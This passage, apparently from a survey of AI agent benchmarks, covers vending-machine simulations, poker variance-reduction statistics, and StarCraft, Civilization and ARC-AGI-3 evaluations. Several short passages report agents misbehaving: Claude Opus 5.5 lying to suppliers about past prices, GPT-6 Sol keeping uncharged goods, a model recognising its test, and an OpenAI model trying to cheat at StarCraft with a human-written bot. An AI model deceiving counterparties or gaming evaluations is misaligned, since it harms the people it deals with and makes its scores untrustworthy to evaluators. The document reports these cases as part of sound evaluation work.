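| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.0 | 11.3 | 1,013 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.5 | 41.8 | 517 | 1,920 |

Each model ran three times. All 15 runs made money, but only the three by GPT-6.1 Sol beat the controller. The gaps are large compared with chance variation, since the controller's own result varied by only about 1% when Shi and colleagues changed the random seed. Still, the models all played in one simulated world with one seed, and three runs are few for a model whose results vary as much as Kimi K3's. The controller saw only what the agents could see, but it had an advantage that the table doesn't show, because its designers also built the simulator and knew which costs mattered.

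#### Does the cheapest model win?

Ranking the models by money gained per dollar of model fees moves GPT-6.1 Sol from first to last and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash up to first. GPT's runs cost about 80 times as much as DeepSeek's but gained 2.9 times as much money.

The ratio can mislead because the fees are tiny compared with the profits. The table's figures imply that a GPT run cost about $240 and a DeepSeek run about $3. At roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, GPT's fees were about 1,700 yuan, less than 1% of the 269,000 yuan it gained. An owner with a single network of machines would still do much better with GPT. The ratio would matter to someone with a fixed budget for model fees and dozens of networks to run.

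#### Restocking with goods that were not there

Agents in AutoVend can send up to 100 restocking instructions in one batch. The engine carries out the valid ones and rejects the others at no charge, giving reasons. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 sent 49 instructions for seven sites, and the engine rejected all of them. The warehouse held 4,701 units in total but too few of the products Kimi's instructions called for, and another order had not yet arrived. Kimi had the total, but its plan needed a count for each product.

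GLM-5.3-Flash made a smaller mistake twice. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. After the rejection it sent the three units to one machine, which was a reasonable fix. Five days later it sent the same four impossible instructions and made the same fix. The agent evidently didn't learn from the first correction, but the rejections didn't lower its score.

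Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how often the engine rejected instructions, so AutoVend's rejection rate can't be compared with the planning studies. Some of the most expensive mistakes in AutoVend were valid actions. Between days 136 and 169, Kimi placed six identical orders for a bundle of 21 products, some of which had sold nothing in that time. It ordered 80 more units of one of the unsold products when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. DeepSeek paid for a visit that added only four units to a campus machine, which had earned 5.14 yuan since the day before.

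### What the final balance hides

The original Vending-Bench's main score is money, so an agent that quits early can outscore one that trades badly for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended in its second week with $476, its starting $500 minus 12 daily fees. GPT-4o sold at least 108 units in every run but averaged $335. Vending-Bench 2 partly corrects this by fixing the run at one year, so an idle agent can no longer stop the fees by giving up early.

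In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and run them on the open internet with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. Because 77 hours is very little time to recover startup costs, the ranking mostly reflects how little each model spent.

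A balance also doesn't show how the agent made its money. In the solo Vending-Bench 2 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another run it invented a quote, and the new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. The simulator accepts all of these actions and counts the money the same as money from careful stock control. Andon Labs found these actions by reading the agents' emails and reasoning. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up.

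Operating measures help to find the cause of a weak result, but most of them can be flattered by inactivity too. Shi and colleagues recorded these, among others:

| Agent | Quality of product choice | Stock wasted | Average shelf fullness | Profit lost to poor prices, yuan per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.992 | 0.60% | 88.9% | 30.18 |
| Rule-based controller | 1.034 | 0.17% | 64.7% | 4.32 |
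| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.817 | 0.27% | 60.7% | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.622 | 1.85% | 82.4% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.500 | 0.16% | 32.5% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.661 | 0.60% | 42.3% | 3.29 |

(The second column compares the expected profit from the agent's products with that from a reference selection. A better selection than the reference scores above 1.)

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and lost the least to poor prices, yet it finished fourth of the five models. Its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all days, when they had no stock to waste or misprice. This is probably also why it earned the most gross profit for each yuan tied up in stock. GPT-6.1 Sol, the richest agent, had by far the worst prices. Its pricing shortfall adds up to about 109,000 yuan over 20 machines and 180 days.

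Waste therefore needs to be reported alongside the share of days with empty shelves. DeepSeek's machines were empty on 1.67% of days, or three days out of 180. The first order takes three days to arrive, so DeepSeek practically never ran out afterwards, and neither did GPT. The two agents differed in the profit from each visit. Shi and colleagues took the gross profit between one visit and the next, subtracted the visit fee and divided by the number of days. GPT earned about twice as much as DeepSeek on this measure. It leaves out rent and spoilage, but it does show when an agent pays 35 yuan to deliver four snacks.

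Another question is whether agents improve with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. DeepSeek was earning more gross profit by then, but extra rent and visits offset most of the gain. The weather and holidays also differed between the two periods, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn.

### How far the simulated customers can be trusted

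Shi and colleagues based their simulated customers on six months of sales from 99 real machines. To test the simulation, they ran it for eight later weeks at 67 machines and compared the results with real sales. Total simulated sales were within 0.7% of the real total. Weekly sales at individual machines were off by 47% on average, weighted by volume, compared with 56% when assuming that each machine would repeat its average for the previous four weeks.

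That test used normal prices and mild weather, so it says little about how customers react to a price change. The researchers chose those reactions themselves. In the simulator, a product's appeal is proportional to

(price ÷ reference price)^−*ε*

where *ε*, the price elasticity, lies between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the site. With *ε* = 3, a 10% price rise cuts the appeal by about a quarter. If real customers care less about price, the best prices are higher than the simulator implies, and the pricing column in the table could look quite different.

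Shi and colleagues also chose how strongly a full machine attracts customers. Appeal rises with the square root of fullness, so products in a half-full machine have 71% of the appeal of those in a full one. GPT kept its machines fuller than any other agent did, so some of its lead may depend on this formula. Rerunning the agents with different settings would show how much. The findings about rejected instructions and wasteful visits are more solid, because an agent can't deliver missing stock however customers behave.

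The simulated demand in the original Vending-Bench is less well supported. GPT-4o made up each product's elasticity, reference price and normal sales, and Backlund and Petersson report no comparison with real sales. The method has been public since 2025, and newer models can recall it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, describes one such case. During a Vending-Bench 2 run, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the test and recalled from the paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales.

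Claude remembered the form of the equations but didn't have the numbers, and it finished only 12th. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its suspicion may have made it cautious, or it may be a poor negotiator. Testing it in an unfamiliar business with the same costs and delays would help distinguish these explanations.

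## Separating skill from luck in game scores

Any game score mixes skill with luck, so luck may explain some of the smaller gaps between the models in AutoVend. Luck has several sources, and each needs its own remedy.

| Source of luck | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The deal or map | One player gets the better cards | Play each seed from both seats, or correct for the cards afterwards |
| Who moves first | White's small advantage in chess | Give each player each seat equally often |
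| The opponent's random choices | The opponent bluffs at a bad moment | Correct for them if their probabilities are known, or play more games |
| The model's own sampling | The model answers the same position differently | Play more games |

How much the first move matters depends on the game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists moving first as a small advantage in chess but a decisive one in Four in a Row, where the first player can force a win. Chess has no cards to deal, so the only balancing it needs is for each model to play White and Black equally often. In the Game Arena chess contest (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*), each model plays every other model 20 times with each colour.

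The model's own sampling is the hardest source of luck to correct for, because the evaluator usually doesn't know how likely the model was to choose each action. The only general remedy is to repeat the game, and pass@k and pass^k need several attempts at each task for the same reason.

### How uncertain a win rate is

In Lucca's study, Llama 3.1 8B won 5 of its 50 games against the random player, or 10%. Its long-run win rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, and the method behind it captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. One good method for win rates is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of games and *z* = 1.96,

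interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 5 wins in 50 games, the Wilson interval is 4.3% to 21.4%. The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly when the win rate is near 0% or 100%. For an agent with no wins in 50 games, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, whereas the Wilson interval extends to 7.1%.

Suppose a second agent wins 12 of 50 games, or 24%. Its interval is 14.3% to 37.4%. A true rate of 18% would fit both agents, so the results don't justify ranking one above the other. However, two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. With 5 and 14 wins, for example, the intervals overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a *p*-value below 0.05. When intervals overlap, the evaluator should test the difference or play more games before ranking the agents. Halving the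 width of an interval takes about four times as many games.

These formulas assume independent games. In *Seeding for Success*, Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) prove that the formulas still work when some seeds favour one player, as long as every game uses a fresh seed and ends in a win or a loss. But if an evaluator replays one map 50 times, the interval applies only to that map. Poker hands are not independent either if the model remembers earlier ones, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues treat each session of 100 hands as one unit when they estimate uncertainty.

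Comparing players by money or chips won can take far more games than comparing them by win rate. Poker researchers usually report big blinds won per hundred hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), a poker program played 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the winner of a 2018 computer poker competition. It won 1.35 ± 3.67 big blinds per hundred hands, a result too uncertain to show which program is stronger. With the same luck per hand, the margin over 5,000 hands would be about ±49.

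### Players that give a score its scale

Even a precise score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic et al., 2026) tested language models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands. It also tested four players that need no intelligence. One that always folded, or checked when it couldn't fold, lost 64.6 big blinds per hundred hands.

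An agent that folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and one big blind in the other, so it can lose at most 75 big blinds per hundred hands. GTO Wizard sometimes folds first, which reduces the loss to about 65. A model that loses more than that would do better by folding every hand.

The random player lost 285 and a player that always checked or called lost 241. Beating a random player is therefore a very weak test of poker skill, although several models in hexfolk failed it. A rule-based player is a stronger test because it shows whether the model does better than a short list of instructions. In AutoVend, only one of five models did.

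### Playing each seed from both seats

Suppose two equally strong players meet on a seed that gives the first seat a 90% chance of winning. They play it twice, swapping seats after the first game. Player A, who starts in the first seat, has a 90% chance of winning the first game and a 10% chance of winning the second.

| Result for player A | Probability |
|---|---|
| Wins both | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
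| Wins one | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Loses both | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

A wins one game on average. The variance is the average squared distance from that number, which is 0.09 × 1² + 0.82 × 0² + 0.09 × 1² = 0.18. In general, if *p* is the first seat's chance of winning,

variance of wins per pair = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The number of wins in two independent even games has a variance of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. The variance is the same for two games on fresh seeds if half of the seeds give one seat a 90% chance of winning and the other half give the other seat that chance, because each game is still even before the seed is drawn. Playing both games on the same seed with the seats swapped removes 64% of that variance, but it removes none if every seed is fair.

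If a seed completely decides which side wins, every pair of games on it ends 1–1 and the variance is zero. A stronger player would get the same result, so these games provide no information about skill despite their low variance.

Goodman and colleagues measured how much seeds matter in a range of tabletop games. For each of 200 seeds per game, they had copies of the same search program play 1,000 games and recorded how often the first player won. If the seed had no effect, only about 1% of these win rates should fall outside a narrow band. The table shows the share that fell outside it and the difference between the best and worst seeds for the first player after removing the most extreme 5%. The last two columns give the variance per game.

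| Game | Seeds outside the band | Best seed minus worst | Variance, separate games | Variance, seats swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and Boxes | 0% | 6 points | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| Dominion | 56% | 27 points | 0.249 | 0.243 |
| Colt Express | 86% | 50 points | 0.248 | 0.220 |
| Sushi Go | 76% | 67 points | 0.249 | 0.204 |
| Poker | 95% | 99 points | 0.249 | 0.113 |

Swapping seats usually helped only a little, even in games where the seed clearly mattered. A seed that moves the first player's chance from 50% to 65% reduces the variance by just 9%, since 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Poker was the exception, but in this version each player had only five big blinds, and many games lasted a single hand. The result shouldn't be applied to poker with deep stacks. For 1,000 games, the poker variances imply that the 95% interval shrinks from 6.2 percentage points wide to about 4.2. (The paper prints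 3.5, which doesn't match its own variance.)

The seed generally mattered more as the players got stronger, because weak players often waste good hands that strong players turn into wins. In Catan, a game of trading and settlement, the seed had no effect on random players. With stronger players, the starting map mattered considerably more than the later dice rolls. An estimate of luck made with weak agents may therefore be too low for stronger ones.

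Some luck remains even when models replay a game with their seats swapped, because the two games can unfold differently. In Game Arena's poker contest, each pair of models plays 20,000 hands, with each sequence of 100 deals played twice so that the models can exchange seats and cards. The cards are identical, but the models bet differently and learn different things about each other. The software can keep chance events the same in both games by using separate streams of random numbers for the game and the players. Otherwise, an extra random choice by one player could change every later shuffle.

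### Subtracting the luck with AIVAT

Swapping seats cancels luck by arranging the games in pairs. AIVAT, short for Action-Informed Value Assessment Tool, instead estimates how lucky each event was and subtracts that luck from the score. It works in four steps:

1. Before the match, the evaluator chooses a function *v* that estimates how many chips the agent will win from any position.
2. At each chance event, the evaluator averages *v* over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. This average is the value before the event.
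3. The luck is the value after the event minus the value before it.
4. The evaluator subtracts the luck of every event from the agent's actual result.

The same steps apply to a player's choices if the evaluator knows how likely that player was to make each one. As a formula,

corrected result = result − Σ [*v*(what happened) − Σₐ *p*(*a*) *v*(*a*)]

where the outer sum covers the events and the inner one covers the possible outcomes *a* of each event.

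In an invented game, the agent gets a good card 25% of the time and wins 6 chips. Otherwise, it gets a bad card and loses 2. The evaluator estimates the good card's value at 8 chips, which is slightly too high.

| | Good card (25%) | Bad card (75%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | +6 | −2 | 0 | 12 |
| Estimated value after the card | +8 | −2 | +0.5 | |
| Luck (estimate minus 0.5) | +7.5 | −2.5 | 0 | |
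| Corrected result | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

The variance falls by a factor of 16, so the evaluator needs a sixteenth as many hands for the same precision. The wrong estimate doesn't change the average, because the luck is the difference between a value and that value's own average, and so always averages to zero. Bad estimates can still add noise. If the evaluator had valued the good card at −6 and the bad one at +2, the average would still be zero, but the variance would rise to 48.

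Full AIVAT also uses the fact that players can't see each other's cards. If the evaluator knows one player's strategy, it can work out which other hands that player might have played the same way. The opponent would have acted the same against any of those hands, so the evaluator averages the result over them.

GPT-5.4's match against GTO Wizard shows how large these corrections can be. GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per hundred hands in actual chips, so it appeared to beat a superhuman opponent. Averaging over the hands that GTO Wizard might have held reduced this to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for luck in the cards and 13.8 for luck in GTO Wizard's choices left −17.8.

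AIVAT is unbiased only if the probabilities are correct, the evaluator decides which events to adjust for before seeing how they turn out, and the value function is fixed without using the hand it will score. In the benchmark, GTO Wizard's strategy is known but the language model's is not, so luck from the model's own sampling remains in the score.

### Value estimates chosen after the match

Breaking the last condition can produce almost any result. Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* with 10,000 published hands between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. After seeing the hands, they adjusted the value estimates to make the corrected scores vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per hundred hands, which is impossible because one player's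 winnings in poker are another's losses.

Kim and Sandholm then adjusted the estimates separately for each player to support a chosen conclusion. Using the same hands, they made it appear both that every player was a winner and that every player was a loser, with *p*-values below 10⁻⁶⁰. They know of no published evaluation that made this mistake, but a reader can't rule it out unless the evaluators state when they finalized the value function.

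The same study proposes giving less weight to hands whose value estimates are uncertain. This reduced the standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty, from 9.9 to 7.5 big blinds per hundred hands. Weighting can bias the score if the uncertain hands tend to have better or worse results than the others. Kim and Sandholm estimate that this bias was small, about 0.3.

### Stopping a match early

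An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of being wrong when it is checked once, at a planned point. Each hand costs money, so testers may want to check the interval after every hand and stop once the result looks clear. Over thousands of checks, the chance that it is wrong at least once is much higher than 5%.

*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated 2,000 matches in which the true difference was zero. It checked the interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th and stopped each match as soon as the interval excluded zero. This wrongly found a difference in 61% of the matches, typically after about 59 hands.

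A confidence sequence solves the problem with intervals wide enough to hold simultaneously at every point in the match. Li and colleagues combine these sequences with AIVAT and let the value function learn during the match. This learning introduces no bias if the function used to score each hand was trained only on earlier hands.

They tested two versions. The asymptotic version adapts to the luck it observes, but its guarantee holds only in the long run. It was wrong in 10.4% of the simulated matches, about twice the intended rate, which is still far better than 61%. The exact version holds for a match of any length, but it needs a limit *B* on how large a single corrected result can be. However little the results vary, its margin after *t* hands is at least

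4*B* ln(2/0.05) ÷ *t*

If *B* is 200 big blinds, establishing a margin of one big blind per hand takes at least 2,951 hands. Raw results can't exceed this limit because players start each hand with 200 big blinds. Results corrected by AIVAT could exceed it, and Li and colleagues proved a limit for corrected results only in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker.

Plomecka and colleagues use a less formal approach for Game Arena. Their scheduler assigns a pair of models fewer additional games as it becomes clearer which model ranks higher, which saved 61.7% of games. They describe the scheduler's confidence figure as a signal for scheduling, not a calibrated probability.

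### Why the reported savings differ

The published savings range from 1.37-fold to 74-fold, mainly because the studies compare different things.

| Reported saving | Compared with | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times fewer hands | Raw chips | General figure for AIVAT from Provost and colleagues |
| 54 times lower variance | Raw chips | Median of 15 language-model agents in *AV-AIVAT* |
| 74 times fewer hands | Raw chips | Same agents, asymptotic stopping rule |
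| 1.37 times fewer hands | Raw chips | Nearly the same agents, exact stopping rule |
| 43% fewer hands | The same correction without weights | Pluribus hands, with its strategy unknown |

The 74-fold and 1.37-fold savings come from the same kind of match. The exact rule saves only 1.37-fold because its minimum margin depends on the largest possible result, so lower variance helps it little. That figure is only illustrative, because the limit for corrected results is unproven.

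Both savings apply to a margin of ±1 big blind per hand, or ±100 per hundred hands. That margin is too wide for most comparisons between models, because the best model in the GTO Wizard Benchmark and the player that always folds are only about 49 big blinds per hundred hands apart. Even with AIVAT, ranking good models takes thousands of hands.

The 43% figure is measured against an unusually weak baseline, Kim and Sandholm's correction without weights, which had a higher standard error (9.9) than raw chips (8.8). The weighted version needs about 27% fewer hands than raw chips. The original Pluribus researchers, who knew the program's strategy, got a standard error of 2.5, which corresponds to about 12 times fewer hands than raw chips. Knowing one player's strategy therefore helped much more than the weighting, and the reduction is close to the tenfold one usually claimed. The 54-fold reduction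 may reflect better value estimates or a different mix of players, so other evaluators shouldn't expect the same.

### Language models against GTO Wizard

Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands, starting every hand with 200 big blinds. The models received the state of the hand and the legal actions but no calculator or other tools. GPT-5.4's match alone cost $1,915 and took 636 hours, so playing ten times as many hands to average out luck, instead of correcting for it, would have been very expensive.

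The benchmark's summary table gives an error margin of one standard error for most of the newest GPT models and a 95% margin, about twice as large, for most other players. The table below uses 95% margins throughout. All figures are in big blinds per hundred hands.

| Player | Raw chips | Corrected by AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 ± 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 ± 7.3 |
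| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | −58.7 | −60.9 ± 15.0 |
| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 ± 3.4 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Random | −301.7 | −284.9 ± 29.6 |

GPT-5.3 has the best score, but its interval overlaps those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the benchmark doesn't establish a winner. It does show that GPT-5.3 is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o did about as well as the player that always folds. (The summary table lists GPT-4o at −64.9, which doesn't change this comparison.) GPT-4 did much worse than either. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 is far too large to be luck.

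Some of the remaining losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 confused hands of one suit with hands of two suits about 2% of the time.

Newer models and better harnesses have reduced the losses further. For *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) had human experts write a library of poker advice. At each decision, a program describes the situation, retrieves the relevant advice and narrows the choice to reasonable actions. The language model then picks one of those actions.

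| Model | Default prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |

The margin for Opus 4.6 with the default prompt is one standard error, and the others probably are too. If so, the 95% margins would be about twice as wide, and the gains for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are unlikely to be luck, while the gain for Opus 4.7 is uncertain. GPT-5.5 with the default prompt isn't clearly better than GPT-5.3. The scores with PokerSkill also reflect the experts' library.

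### Mistakes that a fixed opponent doesn't punish

AIVAT can make a score precise, but the score still measures play against only one opponent. GTO Wizard AI approximates an equilibrium strategy, which is very hard to exploit, and doesn't adapt to the player it faces. Provost and colleagues point out that playing against such an opponent reveals only some kinds of mistake.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the problem. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. Against an opponent using that strategy, a player that always chooses rock breaks even on average, as a perfect player would, but an opponent that notices the habit can win every round with paper.

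Poker agents can have similar habits. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others it played. An attentive opponent could fold to the second raise. GTO Wizard doesn't look for such patterns, so an agent could improve its benchmark score and still be easy to beat.

Game Arena's poker contest gives opponents more opportunity to exploit an agent's habits. According to Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the models see the full history of their 100-hand session, including both players' private cards once each hand ends. A predictable agent can lose heavily, but only if its opponents are good enough to notice the pattern.

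## Public contests and leaderboards

Public contests often test models soon after release, in richer games than most controlled experiments use. The results are best treated as observations of what agents did, because they usually can't show why. Organisers may change the model, the harness and the scoring at the same time, and some pairs of agents meet only once.

### Writing a StarCraft player and playing live

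Two contests of autumn 2026 use StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model has one hour to write a bot, a program that plays the game on its own. The model starts with a bot that only mines, the code of three demonstration bots, and libraries for simulating battles and analysing maps. It can play practice games and read summaries of them. When the hour ends, the harness collects the bot, and the model takes no part in the scored games.

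Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, had agents play live instead. They read the state of the game and send commands while the clock runs.

| | StarSkirmish v0.2 | Brood War Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 9 models, 5 bots each | 19 systems, each a model at one reasoning setting |
| Opponents | 10 competitive human-written bots and 3 demonstration bots | The other 18 systems |
| Games | 234 per bot (13 opponents × 3 maps × 6) | 18 per system, 171 in total |
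| Leader | GPT-6 Astra | Astra at extra-high reasoning effort, 18 wins and no losses |
| Gap to strong play | Astra won 7% of games against the three strongest bots | No system above beginner level, in Swerdlow's judgement |

Astra's 7% corresponds to about 19 wins in 270 games. GPT-6.1 Sol came second in StarSkirmish at just over a tenth of Astra's cost per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed, with average win rates between 37% and 39%. The order of these three means little, because Gemini's best and worst bots differed by 18 percentage points and Opus's by 8. Only five programs played each model's 1,170 games, so the results are much weaker evidence for comparing models than 1,170 independent games would be.

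The best predictor of a model's score was how often it practised against the seven strongest bots. Such practice evidently wasn't essential, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots. The 13 practice opponents are also the 13 scored opponents, so a model could do well either by writing a generally strong bot or by tuning one to beat those 13. Adding a few unseen opponents would help tell these apart.

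Slow decisions put agents at a disadvantage in live play. In one match, Grok 4.6 produced 11,138 tokens of reasoning but sent only six batches of commands in 43 minutes, and it never fielded a combat unit. Sending a single worker to harass the enemy base worked surprisingly well, because opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond. Swerdlow also logged unspent resources, much as the StarCraft II studies did. After five minutes, Grok 4.6 had an average of 537 unspent minerals and 2 army units, while Astra had 241 minerals and about 8 units.

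Swerdlow suggests that thinking time may explain why some lower reasoning settings did better. GPT-5.6 Sol won 13 matches at medium effort, 12 at low and 11 at extra-high, but with 18 matches at each setting, these differences could easily be due to chance. Astra won more matches at higher effort, with 14 at low, 16 at medium and 18 at extra-high. The recorded games are better evidence than the leaderboard that time spent thinking can make an agent lose a match.

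The way an agent divides its work can also hurt its performance. OpenAI's models often created separate subagents for the economy, army production and army control. The subagents communicated little, so the one controlling the army often sent each new soldier to attack alone, unaware of the larger force that the others were planning.

Astra leads both contests, but they measure different abilities. In StarSkirmish, a model that forgets to build Pylons can fix the error once in its program. A live agent has to notice low supply every time it occurs, and Astra's winning system managed only about 13 actions per minute. LLM Skirmish (2026), an earlier contest in which models write code to play a strategy game, points to a similar gap, since models can complete whole coding projects but struggle to get out of a cave in Pokémon Red. A match between a StarSkirmish bot and a live agent would compare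 the two kinds of play directly, and the bot would probably win easily.

In *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, Lane (2026) reports that the model tried to gain an advantage by using a human-written bot. Organisers therefore need to check that the play they are scoring is the model's own.

### A good plan and an unnoticed threat

*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes games from CivBench, where models play Civilization VI, a strategy game that lasts hundreds of turns. A player can win in six ways, including science, culture, religion and diplomacy. In the main example, the agent had a dominant trade network by the middle of the game, had allies on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory.

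French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about a hundred turns. By the time the agent recognised the threat, it had no peaceful way to stop it. On turn 305, the agent destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons, but France still won by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

The harness offers 76 commands, and the agent sees almost nothing that it doesn't request. The general overview is four lines long. In a sample from another game, it covers the player's own money, science, culture, cities and units but leaves out rivals. Enemy soldiers two tiles from a city appear only if the agent asks for its list of units. The developer calls this the sensorium effect, meaning that an agent that must request each piece of information misses whatever it doesn't think to ask for.

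Having the right command wasn't always enough. In another game, France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns while the agent built a strong scientific economy, even though the agent had commands for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them. The agents in the October 2026 planning study also rarely checked the state, but in that study only their own actions could change it. In Civilization, rivals change the state every turn, so an agent's picture of the game can be outdated even if it tracks its own moves perfectly.

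A single game can show that a behavior is possible. In the game against France, the agent built and held a strong position over hundreds of turns but overlooked a slow threat for much of that time. Games like this are useful for finding failures to test for.

The same game can't show how often agents fail this way or whether the harness caused the failure. One failure in one game gives a 95% Wilson interval of 21% to 100% for the failure rate, and even that overstates the evidence, because people tend to write up their most dramatic games. To test whether the harness was the cause, a researcher could replay the same maps many times with and without an automatic line reporting rivals' culture and religion.

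### Experiments with the parts of a harness

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides a harness for six video games, with perception, memory and reasoning modules that can each be switched on or off. If an agent improves greatly with the perception module on, it was probably losing because it misread the screen. If only the memory module helps, the agent may have been reading each screen correctly but forgetting what it had tried. The eight possible combinations of modules matter because a memory full of misread screens could make play worse.

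The games were difficult for the 13 models but still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones. Hu and colleagues identify weaknesses in the models' ability to extract the game state from images, reflect on past play, reason about space and time, and use long histories.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared agent strategies across 12 commercial games and 15 models. In Super Mario, for example, the model uses a reflection step to compare Mario's position before and after his last action. If he is still in the same place in front of bricks, the model writes a criticism of that action. In a separate step, it reads the criticism and chooses how high to jump. Such extended workflows helped proprietary models but gave open models little benefit.

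That difference is a problem for leaderboards. Suppose a proprietary model scores 50 with a simple harness and 60 with an elaborate one, and an open model scores 45 and 46 with the same two harnesses. The gap grows from 5 points to 14, although neither model has changed. The models in both studies probably date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of their gains are weak evidence about current models.

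StarSkirmish shows how hard it is to isolate the harness's effect when other things change too. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, ran every model in the same harness for the September edition, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied for first. In October, each model ran in its own company's harness, and Astra was clearly ahead while Opus was in a three-way tie for third. But McPheeters had also raised the reasoning effort, added a strong opponent, replaced Elo ratings with win rates and stopped playing the models' bots against one another. Any of these changes could have contributed to the new order.

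### Counting actions against human players

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides a clearer comparison of harnesses. It consists of small, abstract, turn-based games, each with several levels. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out a measure called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If a typical first-time human player needs *h* actions to complete a level and the agent needs *a*, then

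level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is an average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because later levels require the player to have mastered the rules. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
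| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The total is 4.90 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 32.7%. The agent finished four of the five levels but lost many points because it was slow and missed the last one. Perfect play on the first four levels would have scored at most 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%. The final result is the average of the scores from all games.

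This score combines completion and efficiency, so a reader can't work out either one from the total. An agent that finishes every level but takes 41% more actions than people scores about 50%. An agent that finishes half the games as efficiently as people and completes no levels in the rest gets about the same score.

The score also counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can think at length or simulate thousands of moves in its own code without losing points. This makes sense if each action in the real game is risky or uses a lot of resources, but the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. A score of 100% therefore means that the agent needed little experience of the game, but it doesn't show that the agent worked the way people did or with as little effort.

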